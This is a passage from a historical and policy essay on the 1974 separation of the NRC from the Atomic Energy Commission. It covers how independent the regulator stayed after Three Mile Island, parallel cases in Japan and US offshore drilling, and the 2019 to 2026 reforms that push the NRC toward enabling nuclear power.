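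| The AEC | Renamed, with the same commissioners | Abolished | Abolished |
| Senior staff | An executive director | Three directors of equal rank | Three directors and an executive director |
| Safety research | No separate office | Its own office | Its own office |
| Penalties for failing to report a safety defect | None | Civil and criminal | Civil |
| Deadline for telling the public about a significant incident | None | 5 days | 15 days |
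| Help for citizens' groups in licensing cases | None | Technical studies and legal fees | None |

The conference committee explained that abolishing the AEC instead of renaming it would leave the president freer to choose new commissioners. The committee dropped the provision for paying parties' legal fees because the AEC was already considering several cases on the issue, and it took no position on whether the fees should be paid.

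On 9 October the House approved the final text by 372 votes to 1 (Voteview). The Senate agreed the next day, and Ford signed the bill on 11 October. The two new agencies began work on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history of the break-up by historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy.

### What the regulator received

In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Congress found it "in the public interest" to separate the AEC's licensing and regulatory work from its other functions. It also required "adequacy of technical and other resources" for each. The old argument against a split was that a separate regulator would lack these resources.

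Like the AEC before it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with equal votes. No more than three may belong to the same party. Members serve staggered five-year terms, and the president can remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The president also chooses the chairman and can replace that person as chairman at any time.

Congress created separate offices for reactors, nuclear materials and research. It allowed their directors to report directly to the commissioners, so that the executive director could not, in the conferees' words, "suppress or limit information" the commissioners needed. This made the staff less likely to work on a problem for months before telling the commissioners, as they had with the Brookhaven update, but the commissioners could still decide not to publish.

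The research office was the Senate's most important addition. Under the original bill, the regulator would have relied on ERDA's staff and outside contractors, much as the AEC's regulatory staff had relied on the development division. The senators wanted the regulator to have its own research managers and expected most of the AEC's 54 safety research staff to move to the new office. About $53 million of the new commission's planned $125 million operating budget for 1975 was for safety research. The laboratories went to ERDA, but Congress required ERDA to give the regulator access to them and to do paid research for it.

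The conferees accepted the office but limited its purpose to "confirmatory assessment", meaning research to check the safety claims of companies that wanted licences. They included testimony from Ray, who argued that a regulator that produced basic design data would later have to defend its own work when it judged a plant, creating a new conflict of interest. She thought companies should have to prove that their designs were safe. Her concern was reasonable, but the limit was hard for the regulator to apply. A study of what would happen if every safeguard failed, for example, might go well beyond checking a company's application.

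### What ERDA received

ERDA took over the AEC's nuclear weapons work, naval reactors, uranium enrichment, breeder programme and national laboratories, along with everything else the AEC did except licensing and related regulation. Congress also gave ERDA coal research from the Department of the Interior, solar heating and geothermal power from the National Science Foundation, and work on new car engines from the Environmental Protection Agency.

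The Senate committee estimated that $3.8 billion of ERDA's $4.2 billion budget would come from the AEC. Weapons and military production would receive $1.5 billion, slightly more than the AEC's whole civilian energy programme. Congress tried to keep nuclear power from dominating ERDA's civilian work. It created six assistant administrators, only one of them for nuclear energy, and required the two top officials to have experience suited to managing a full range of energy research. The Senate had also wanted to guarantee each non-military programme at least 7 per cent of the civilian budget, but the conferees removed the guarantee.

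ERDA received 6,320 of the AEC's own employees and the NRC received 1,970, almost a quarter of the total. The NRC's share of the money was much smaller. In the White House memo *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the budget director estimated about $140 million for the NRC and $4.2 billion for ERDA. Much of the gap came from ERDA's laboratories and factories, where contractors employed about 85,000 people. A licensing agency did not need to spend that much, but it did need enough experts to question the work.

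Congress left ERDA responsible for the safety of its own weapons plants, research reactors and most of its other facilities. The Senate committee relied on one of ERDA's assistant administrators to inspect them. The NRC would regulate commercial power plants and license ERDA's future demonstration reactors and certain storage sites for highly radioactive waste.

### Energy supply or conflict of interest

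The committee reports show that most of the urgency behind the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 came from the part that created the Energy Research and Development Administration. The NRC (2014) has written that the United States "led the way" in credible nuclear oversight through the Act, by separating the regulator from the promoter. This fairly describes the part that created the NRC.

The Senate committee listed consolidating energy research as the Act's first purpose and improving the regulation of nuclear power as its second. It called separating the AEC's functions an "additional purpose", a response to "growing criticism that there is a basic conflict" between them. Congress kept this order in the Act, first declaring the need to develop every source of energy and then turning to licensing. The budget director followed the same order in his memo to Ford, but he counted separation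 as one of three major purposes and called it "a reform long sought by many groups".

The timing also suggests that energy mattered more than the conflict of interest. Critics had complained about the AEC's two roles for nearly twenty years, and Nixon's 1971 plan would have kept them together. He proposed a separate regulator only when he wanted the AEC's laboratories for a new energy agency, and after the oil embargo he asked Congress to hurry. His administration also offered to keep the same commissioners under a new name, which it is unlikely to have done if its main aim was to end the conflict of interest.

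Concern about the AEC's conflicting roles affected the kind of regulator Congress created. The House would have separated promotion from regulation and changed little else. The Senate insisted on new appointments, a research office and public notice of incidents, which it defended as ways to make the regulator strong and independent. The energy crisis may have hastened the split by years, but Congress would probably have created a weaker regulator without the critics and Ribicoff's committee.

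### Whether the withheld study mattered

The Brookhaven update had been public for more than a year when Congress passed the Act, and the leading sponsors in both houses knew of its history. Holifield had asked for the update in 1964, and Harold Price had written to Ribicoff about it in 1965.

The Senate committee explained the need for a new regulator by citing the growth of the industry, the small regulatory budget, plutonium theft, emergency cooling and the need for independent research. It did not mention WASH-740 or the update, and the budget director did not mention the study to President Ford either. Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Ramey both testified, so someone may have raised the update at a hearing, and it may have added to the general distrust. But the official reasons for the Act do not support the claim that Congress split the AEC because of the update.

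The Senate tried to address the kind of secrecy that had surrounded the update. Its bill would have amended the Freedom of Information Act so that the new commission could release internal memoranda and letters relating to safety, like those in the Brookhaven papers. It would also have opened company secrets about safety, unless publication would irreparably harm a company's competitive position. The conferees deleted the whole section, so the law that split the Commission gave the public no stronger right to see a regulator's unfinished work.

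### The end of the Joint Committee

The Joint Committee lost its main source of power when Congress broke up the agency it oversaw. Walker quotes two observers of the committee's early years who wrote that "the Joint Committee was Congress as far as atomic-energy matters were concerned". The committee could have that much control while one agency did all the government's nuclear work and little else. ERDA also dealt with coal, solar power and conservation, which interested many other committees.

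Congress began to recognise this in the 1974 Act. It told ERDA to keep "the appropriate congressional committees" fully informed, without singling out the Joint Committee. The Senate had wanted government auditors to send their review of the new regulator to the chairmen of three committees, including the Joint Committee. The conferees instead required the review to go to Congress as a whole, because so many committees now dealt with energy.

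The committee's most powerful members were also leaving. Anderson had retired in January 1973, Holifield left Congress at the end of 1974, and John Pastore, the senior senator on the committee, retired two years later. In January 1977 the House took away the committee's authority over legislation, and Congress abolished the committee later that year. Wellock and Boyle note that ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy on 1 October.

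Several committees in each chamber took over the Joint Committee's work. In the House, the Interior Committee under Morris Udall, who had questioned the summary of WASH-1400, took a leading part in overseeing the NRC. An NRC chairman now had to satisfy several committees, and some of their members were openly sceptical of nuclear power. He could no longer settle a sensitive matter with one member of Congress, as Seaborg had with Holifield in 1965.

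## Whether separation made the regulator independent, 1975 to 2012

When the NRC opened in January 1975, it had no duty to develop reactors or encourage companies to build them. It also had its own research budget, so a development division could no longer divert research money to a favourite project, as Milton Shaw's had at the AEC.

Under the 1974 Act, the AEC's rules and licences remained in force, its unfinished cases continued, and nearly 2,000 of its employees moved to the NRC. The Senate had wanted to abolish the AEC partly so that the president could choose new commissioners, but President Ford chose an AEC commissioner, William Anders, as the first NRC chairman and the AEC's general counsel, Marcus Rowden, as one of the other four members. Joseph Hendrie, who had warned in 1972 that banning pressure-suppression containments could end nuclear power, became chairman in 1977.

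In one of its last big decisions, the AEC ordered 21 boiling-water reactors to shut down in September 1974 so that their owners could look for cracked pipes. The NRC gave 23 reactors a similar order within two weeks of opening. A strict decision after 1975 therefore doesn't by itself show that the split made the regulator stricter.

### What the Kemeny panel found

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led to a closer examination of the NRC than Congress had ever made of the AEC. President Jimmy Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In its report that October, the commission noted that Congress had meant to separate the NRC from promotion, but quoted one of the NRC's own commissioners, who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying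 to nurture a growing industry".

The quotation is one commissioner's opinion, but the panel also had evidence that the NRC had given way to the industry. By 1975 the agency was considering requiring extra instruments to help operators diagnose an accident. The Atomic Industrial Forum objected, partly because the instruments would cover Class 9 accidents, the severe kind that the AEC had left out of its environmental reviews. The NRC then delayed the requirement. At Three Mile Island, the control room could not display the full range of temperatures in the core, which added to the confusion as operators tried to lower the pressure.

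The panel found other signs that the NRC was reluctant to impose costs. Hendrie had told Congress that the NRC did not apply stricter emergency-planning rules to operating plants because it had to balance cost against safety, but the panel saw no significant cost in upgrading the plans. It also cited government auditors, who had found that the NRC sometimes reduced fines to spare companies financial hardship and merged continuing violations into one.

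The NRC could also license a plant without solving a known safety problem. If the problem affected several plants, the staff could label it "generic" and deal with it separately. In 1976, when the ACRS reviewed the second reactor at Three Mile Island, it recommended more study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the plant began commercial operation. The staff called this a generic issue, and the NRC gave the reactor its operating licence two years later with the issue still open.

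Many of the panel's other findings show disorganisation rather than favour to the industry. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut off emergency cooling water during an incident, as the operators at Three Mile Island would do eighteen months later. The NRC published a description of the incident under the heading "valve malfunction" and did not mention what the operators had done. An inspector who saw the danger tried for about five months in 1978 to get his office to act. He finally went to two commissioners, who took him seriously, but they met him only a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

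The rules for reviewing equipment had a similar gap. Staff concentrated on items labelled "safety-related", a label that companies initially assigned. The relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island did not have the label because operators could close a second valve behind it, and the second valve did not have it because the relief valve was in front. Applicants also only had to analyse accidents in which a single part failed, but several things went wrong at Three Mile Island.

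The commissioners kept their distance from the industry for the sake of impartiality, but they also failed to direct their own agency. They sat as judges in some licensing cases and limited private contact with the people involved more strictly than the panel thought necessary. Yet they delegated most such cases to an appeal board and gave the staff little guidance on safety policy.

The panel concluded that "with its present organization, staff, and attitudes" the NRC could not provide an acceptable level of safety. It thought the agency was so preoccupied with licensing that it had not made overall safety its main concern. The NRC had inherited part of the problem from the AEC, which had approved the damaged reactor's original design and granted its construction permit in 1969. But when the NRC wrote a stricter guide for reviewing plants in 1975, it decided not to review plants that already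 had permits against it. One of its senior officials told the panel that, if the staff had done so, they would probably have made Three Mile Island seal its containment on more than one kind of signal. During the accident, the containment stayed unsealed for several hours, until the pressure inside rose, although the panel found that this had little effect on the small releases of radioactivity.

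### Rogovin's report and the reforms

The NRC hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, to lead its own investigation, and he reported in January 1980. Rogovin put more weight on management than on any remaining wish to promote reactors, and described an agency that nobody was really managing. He found that the NRC had concentrated on reviewing plant designs before licensing and had neglected how companies trained their operators and ran their reactors.

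Kemeny's panel and Rogovin wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners, and Kemeny's panel would have let the president dismiss this person at any time. A single head could have given clearer orders, but would have had less protection from a president who wanted reactors built quickly. Carter kept the five-member commission, replaced Hendrie as chairman and in 1980 gave the chairman more control over the staff. According to Wellock and Boyle, the NRC survived an effort to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

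The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year after the accident. It then required better operator training, improved control rooms, more instruments and emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. It stationed inspectors at every plant and set up an office to study operating experience, which the Kemeny panel had found nobody was doing systematically. The power companies formed their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect one another's plants.

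Another weakness of the 1974 Act was that it gave the NRC independence from a promotional agency but left it with penalties that a large company could easily afford. Time's *Energy* reported that the NRC proposed to fine the operator of Three Mile Island $155,000, the most the law allowed. The clean-up would cost about $1 billion, so the fine added almost nothing to the company's reasons for running a plant safely. In 1980 Congress raised the limit to $100,000 a day for each violation.

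### Conflicting duties and regulatory capture

The AEC and the NRC could make the same lenient decision for different reasons. Congress had told the AEC to encourage nuclear power, so an AEC official who worried about the effect of a safety rule on the industry was doing part of the job. The NRC had no such duty. If its officials protected the industry, they did so out of habit or because of regulatory capture, in which an agency legally required to protect the public comes to serve the firms it regulates.

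Gross (1976), in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, a law review note, describes two charges against the AEC. Critics said that the industry had "captured" it, a charge often made against other regulatory agencies, and that its duties to promote and regulate nuclear power were incompatible. On capture, Gross quotes a 1972 opinion by Supreme Court Justice William Douglas, who attributed the problem to advisory committees, friendly working relations and an affinity that grows over time between regulators and the companies they deal with, rather than to corruption in federal agencies.

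An industry can capture its regulator without bribery or secret orders. A company knows more about its own plant than the regulator does, and Kemeny's panel found that companies had a strong financial disincentive to report problems that might lead to stricter rules. A company that stands to lose millions of dollars from a rule will also fight it harder than the many people who would each gain a little safety. The economist George Stigler had argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

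Congress could transfer the AEC's promotional work to another agency on a single day by passing a law, but it could not end the NRC's dependence on companies for information that way. It had also weakened one possible counterweight by dropping the Senate's plan to pay citizens' groups that took part in licensing cases. Gross records that many of these groups saw themselves as the only real opponents in the hearings. Companies complained that the groups caused delays, but Gross cites a federal survey of 28 plants due to open in 1973 that attributed 9 plant-months of delay to legal challenges and 84 to poor labour productivity.

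The NRC's delay of the instruments in the 1970s is the panel's best evidence of capture, because the panel identified the industry group that objected, the group's reason and the effect of the delay during the accident. But regulators are supposed to listen to objections, and the panel did not show that the NRC ignored a stronger technical case against the delay. The inspector's struggle over Davis-Besse is poor evidence of capture, since the NRC could have warned operators at almost no cost to anyone.

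### Delay and enforcement in later decades

An AEC consultant raised the problem of reactors failing to shut down in 1969. The Kemeny panel later used it as its main example of a generic issue that the NRC had left unresolved for years. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand. The NRC settled the matter with a rule in 1984, fifteen years after the consultant raised it and nine years after the AEC was split up.

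*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), claims that such delays were common. After investigating the NRC for two years, POGO accused it of letting significant safety problems "fester for years" during the nearly two decades after Three Mile Island, citing in part the agency's own data about unresolved issues. Those data can show that a problem stayed open for a long time, but not whether the cause was industry pressure, a shortage of staff or a hard engineering question.

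A later case at Davis-Besse left better evidence of motive. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the tubes that pass through the lids of reactor vessels, and it wanted the plants most at risk to inspect the tubes by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for the inspection, but after the owner objected, they let the plant run until mid-February 2002. In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the cooling water.

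The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to reduce the financial harm to the company. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, disputed this. The reason for the delay mattered legally because a federal appeals court had ruled in 1987 that the NRC could consider costs only when requiring more safety than the level it judged adequate. If the inspector general was right, the NRC's staff made the kind of choice that critics of the AEC had blamed on its dual role as promoter and regulator, even though the NRC had no reactor programme to protect in 2001.

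The agency also made decisions that cost companies a great deal. On 13 March 1979, two weeks before Three Mile Island, it ordered the shutdown of five reactors because engineers had used a faulty computer program to calculate how their pipes would withstand earthquakes. In 1981 it suspended the licence of Diablo Canyon in California after the owner discovered that engineers had used the wrong drawings for some of the plant's earthquake supports. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the reactors stayed shut for about two years.

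These orders are hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry controlled the NRC. But in each case the agency was responding to a definite error or breach of the rules. It had more difficulty imposing costly new requirements to address a danger that had not yet caused an accident, as the long dispute over shutdown failures shows. By the 2000s, supporters of nuclear power were also complaining that the agency was too cautious.

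### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan had kept its main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. The Japanese parliament set up an inquiry, which published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). It found that the regulator and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site might cause a total loss of power. The regulator had issued no rule on the danger, and had let the company put off reinforcing the three reactors against earthquakes. Regulators had also told power companies that they need not prepare for a long loss of power, and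 then asked the companies to write the justification. The inquiry called this "regulatory capture" and blamed a lack of expertise as well as the regulator's place in the ministry. In July 2012 it warned that "changing the names of institutions will not solve the problems", and called for a permanent parliamentary committee to supervise the regulator. That September, Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry.

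### Offshore drilling before and after the Gulf spill

The United States had repeated the AEC's combination of duties in offshore oil. The Minerals Management Service, which the Department of the Interior created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated their safety. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and began a spill of more than four million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that safety had often given way to pressure for revenue and quick permits. The agency had tried under several administrations to make companies adopt formal safety management systems, but the industry opposed the rule, which passed only in September 2010. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the inquiry's judgement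 that the agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation. After the spill, the Interior Department divided the agency's work among three offices, for leasing, safety and revenue, and completed the change in October 2011. The inquiry's two chairmen wanted a more independent safety agency within the department because, as ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports, all the divisions still answered to the same senior official. The AEC's reform of 1961 had similarly given regulation its own director but left the same commissioners in charge of both promotion and regulation.

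Neither comparison shows how much harm the combined duties did by themselves. The Japanese regulator was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power, but it also lacked expertise. The American drilling agency had conflicting duties, but it was also short of money and technical staff. In both countries, companies lobbied hard against new rules, as they would have done with a separate regulator.

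After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of large areas of a site. The Japanese regulator did not pass these measures on to Tokyo Electric Power, and the Japanese inquiry thought the accident might have been preventable if the company had adopted them. This is a point in the NRC's favour, though the agency was responding to terrorism and had not foreseen a tsunami.

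### The international rule

In the 1990s, separation became an international obligation. Governments drew up the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the accident at Three Mile Island and the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. They adopted it on 17 June 1994, and it took effect on 24 October 1996. Article 8 requires each country to have a regulatory body with enough authority, competence, money and staff, and to take "appropriate steps to ensure an effective separation" between that body's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

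The article requires countries to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, but it does not require the regulator to be a separate agency or report to a different minister. Japan belonged to the Convention while its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Countries check one another's compliance through peer review. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the process and describes it in *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024). Each government submits a report for a meeting normally held every three years, and other members can send questions and comments. The discussions are confidential, but the IAEA now publishes the national reports unless a government objects. By April 2024 the Convention had 95 members. Other members can embarrass a government whose regulator is weak, but they cannot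 make that government move the regulator out of a ministry.

### Why before and after do not settle it

The obvious test of the 1974 split is to compare safety under the AEC with safety under the NRC, but serious accidents are too rare for that. American commercial water-cooled plants ran for about 200 reactor-years under the AEC without a core melt. They ran for roughly 3,500 under the NRC by 2012, with one. If the risk was the same throughout, at one melt in 3,500 reactor-years, the chance of none in the AEC's 200 years was

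e^(−200/3,500) = 0.94, or 94 per cent.

Even if the risk under the AEC was ten times as high, the chance of no accidents was still about 56 per cent. The AEC's clean record is therefore consistent with its having been either safer or much more dangerous than the NRC. The single accident cannot be clearly attributed to either agency, because the AEC permitted the reactor's construction and the NRC licensed its operation.

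The two agencies' decisions can be compared even though accidents are rare, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation because too much else changed in the same years. James Schlesinger and Dixy Lee Ray had begun to reform the AEC before the split. Courts and the Freedom of Information Act were opening the regulator's work to outsiders, and Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. Orders for new reactors also collapsed in the later 1970s, so a lenient regulator would have had less growth to protect.

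The 1979 accident makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the split. Walker's later book *Three Mile Island* calls it "the single most important event" in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The NRC was much stricter about operators and emergency plans in 1981 than in 1978, although the law on separation had not changed. The same problem arises with the drilling agency. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* examines how the Gulf spill affected public and political views of the balance between producing oil, raising revenue and protecting the environment. If those views changed at the same time as the organisation, either change could explain a stricter regulator.

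Better access to the NRC's records also distorts the comparison. The AEC could keep its arguments over safety private for years. The NRC worked under stronger disclosure laws and, from 1989, had an inspector general who published criticism of its staff. Historians can therefore find more failures by the NRC even if it committed fewer.

When the AEC's staff drafted earthquake rules in the 1960s, Shaw's division objected from inside the agency, and the staff revised the text until the division was satisfied. When the NRC considered requiring new accident instruments in 1975, nobody inside the agency had the job of speaking for reactor development. But the Atomic Industrial Forum objected from outside, and the NRC delayed the requirement.

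## New duties to enable nuclear power, 2019 to 2026

Congress created a separate agency to regulate reactor safety, partly because critics feared that officials who promoted reactors would approve unsafe ones. Supporters of nuclear power have since complained that the agency, the NRC, holds up safe ones. Its officials have a reason to keep asking for more analysis, because Congress and the press will blame them if a plant they approved melts down. If delays make a company give up on a safe plant, a coal-fired plant may run in its place, but nobody will trace the illnesses from its smoke to the NRC.

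### Reactors that nobody built

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), on 23 May 2025. According to the order, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump attributed this to a "fundamental error" by the NRC: trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without proper regard for the cost.

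NuScale, an Oregon company with a small water-cooled reactor design, is an example of how long and expensive a review can be. It applied for approval of the design at the end of 2016, and said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the application. The NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the agency certified the 50-megawatt design in January 2023. Ten months later, NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled plans for the first plant after the expected price of its electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The plant was to use a 77-megawatt version, which the NRC was still reviewing and did not approve until May 2025. Even if the NRC had already approved that version, a price increase of that size would have made the plant's electricity hard to sell.

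Trump's count also overstates the change. It covers only permission to build, so it leaves out the dozens of reactors that had construction permits by 1978 and got their operating licences from the NRC later. Even by the order's wording, the NRC has authorised more reactors than companies have finished. Several power companies obtained licences in the 2010s and never started work, and two companies in South Carolina abandoned a pair of half-built reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The two reactors that opened are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC took about four years to license them, and construction then took more than eleven years and cost over twice as much as expected.

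Reactor orders had collapsed before the NRC could do much to discourage them. American companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only 4 in 1975, the agency's first year. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil embargo, and high interest rates especially raised the cost of plants that took a decade to build. Court rulings and the AEC's own stricter reviews may have contributed, but the rules adopted after Three Mile Island came too late to explain the fall.

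Regulation can still raise a plant's cost after it is licensed, for instance when a new rule forces builders to redo finished work, so the overruns at Vogtle do not show that the NRC is blameless. Slow reviews probably hurt small reactors most, because each one sells less electricity to cover the same paperwork costs. It is much harder to show that faster reviews alone would have led to many new plants.

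### The laws of 2019 and 2024

In the *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act* (2019), Congress eased the burden of NRC fees and told the agency to write a licensing framework for advanced reactors, most of which do not use ordinary water as a coolant. The resulting rule, called Part 53, was meant to speed up licensing, but the NRC did not unveil it until March 2026, seven years after the act, according to a timeline by the investment firm Nucleation Capital.

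The law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) noted that the NRC would still recover about 90 per cent of its costs from the companies it regulates. Trump later accused the agency of "prolonged timelines that maximize fees". But Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the agency then bills applicants and plant owners for most of it, so a longer review has more effect on who pays than on how much the NRC can spend. Applicants still have good reason to resent delays, because they pay by the hour.

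President Joe Biden signed the second law, the ADVANCE Act, on 9 July 2024. It gave the NRC a year to revise its mission statement. The law, as quoted in an NRC staff paper, required the agency to say that it would regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC's old mission was to license and regulate "to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety". In January 2025 it announced a new mission, to protect the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (NRC 2025).

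*Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, describes the Act's purpose as advancing the benefits of nuclear energy. By that reading, the NRC should count blocking a useful plant without good reason as a failure, which directly addresses the problem of one-sided blame.

But the new duty is narrower than the AEC's. Congress told the AEC in 1954 to encourage companies to take part in nuclear power, whereas in 2024 it told the NRC only not to hinder them unnecessarily, and gave it no reactors to develop or subsidies to hand out. One commissioner who supported the new statement stressed in a written vote that the NRC's "bedrock substantive authorities, standards, and major functions" were unchanged. The NRC must still find that a plant adequately protects the public, and under the 1987 court ruling it may not consider costs when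 it decides what is adequate. The new mission can have more effect on what staff ask for beyond that level, such as another study or an extra safeguard.

### Executive Order 14300

Trump cited the ADVANCE Act but used stronger words than the Act did. He wrote that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and he told the agency to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power when it licenses plants. He also set a national goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. That would take about twelve large reactors a year for 25 years, more than twice the rate at which the country authorised its 133 reactors.

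Trump's executive order changed the NRC's timetable but told the agency to act within existing law. A president cannot change the legal standard for a licence by executive order. The NRC would have 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one could keep running, and it could pause the deadline only if the applicant was at fault. The NRC had already set review schedules under the 2019 law, but they were not binding. The NRC says it shortened them to 12 and 18 months in 2025 and then capped the fees for each review. Once a review reaches the cap, the agency can no longer charge the applicant for more work.

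A deadline can force managers to settle arguments that would otherwise go unresolved, but it can also discourage a reviewer from raising a difficult question in the seventeenth month. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said in September 2026 that the agency would take longer if safety required it, and that he trusted the staff to judge when (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). His assurance is hard to reconcile with the order, which makes no exception for a safety question that the applicant did not cause.

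Trump also told the NRC to revise all its regulations, working with the White House budget office and a team from his Department of Government Efficiency. He wanted the final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026, but the agency missed that date. In July it released a 553-page licensing proposal. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) called it possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. Another broad proposal followed in September, and Nieh expected the work to continue well into 2027. Some rules are already final, including one of 30 October, carried by Newsroom America, that is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months.

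In the order, Trump also sought to cut the staff and functions of the ACRS, the panel of outside experts that reviews reactor applications, to the legal minimum. He wanted its licensing reviews limited to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The NRC announced a direct final rule to that effect on 12 November 2026. An agency issues this kind of rule without a prior proposal and normally withdraws it if it receives serious objections. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026) gives 17 December as the last day for comments.

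ACRS chairman Greg Halnon supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Scarce experts may well do more good on a new design than on a routine renewal. But someone has to decide in advance which applications are routine, and in 1966 the committee raised the danger of a melted core breaking the containment while reviewing a third reactor at one site and a second at another.

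### Radiation limits

The NRC sets a maximum radiation dose, and for about fifty years it has also told operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below that limit. This principle follows from the linear no-threshold model, which Gofman and Tamplin assumed in their estimates. Trump's order states that the model lacks a sound scientific basis and directs the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA.

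The NRC has since proposed to drop ALARA and keep the dose limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", with stricter precautions as a worker's dose nears the limit. Nieh said the NRC was "just removing the ambiguity" and expected little change at existing large plants. The NRC had not announced a final version by early December 2026.

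Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that below a few hundred millirem, researchers can hardly tell which cancers radiation caused. This makes it equally difficult to confirm the linear model and to show that such doses are harmless. A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the question in 2006 and kept the model.

The risk to one person is small. At the rate implied by the Academy's 1972 estimate of cancer deaths, someone who received the full public limit of 100 millirem in a year would have about one chance in 57,000 of dying from that exposure. At 1 millirem, the chance would be one in 5.7 million. The effect of dropping ALARA depends on whether operators let doses rise from 1 millirem towards 100.

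### The removal of Christopher Hanson

On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under Biden and whose term ran to 2029. The dismissal email gave no reason, according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Hanson was the first NRC commissioner any president had fired, the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports. The 1974 Act did not let a president remove a commissioner at will, and Hanson said Trump had acted "without cause".

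Some of the objections came from people who want more reactors. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body, warned that arbitrary removals create uncertainty that could delay new plants. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute told Utility Dive that, judging by its voting records, a full Commission was nearly twice as efficient as one with three members.

A year later the Supreme Court largely settled the legal question in Trump's favour. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, it upheld his dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three and overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials whom the president can remove remain accountable to him, and through him to the people (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). Justice Sonia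 Sotomayor, dissenting, named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The ruling did not concern the NRC, but Congress used the same words to protect the members of both commissions, so a dismissed NRC commissioner would now have a weak case.

### Test reactors outside NRC licensing

When Congress broke up the AEC, it left ERDA in charge of the safety of ERDA's own research reactors, and the Department of Energy inherited that authority. For decades the department used it for a few reactors on government land. In May 2025 Trump told the energy secretary, in a separate order, to approve at least three privately designed test reactors, with the goal of starting a chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026.

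*The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes how the resulting Reactor Pilot Program works. The department chose 11 designs from ten companies, several of them for sites outside its laboratories. About thirty of its experts, with around a dozen on loan from the NRC, review each design's safety. Each company also has a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application. The team's members report directly to the secretary. A department lawyer told industry executives at a meeting in June 2025, "Our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier."

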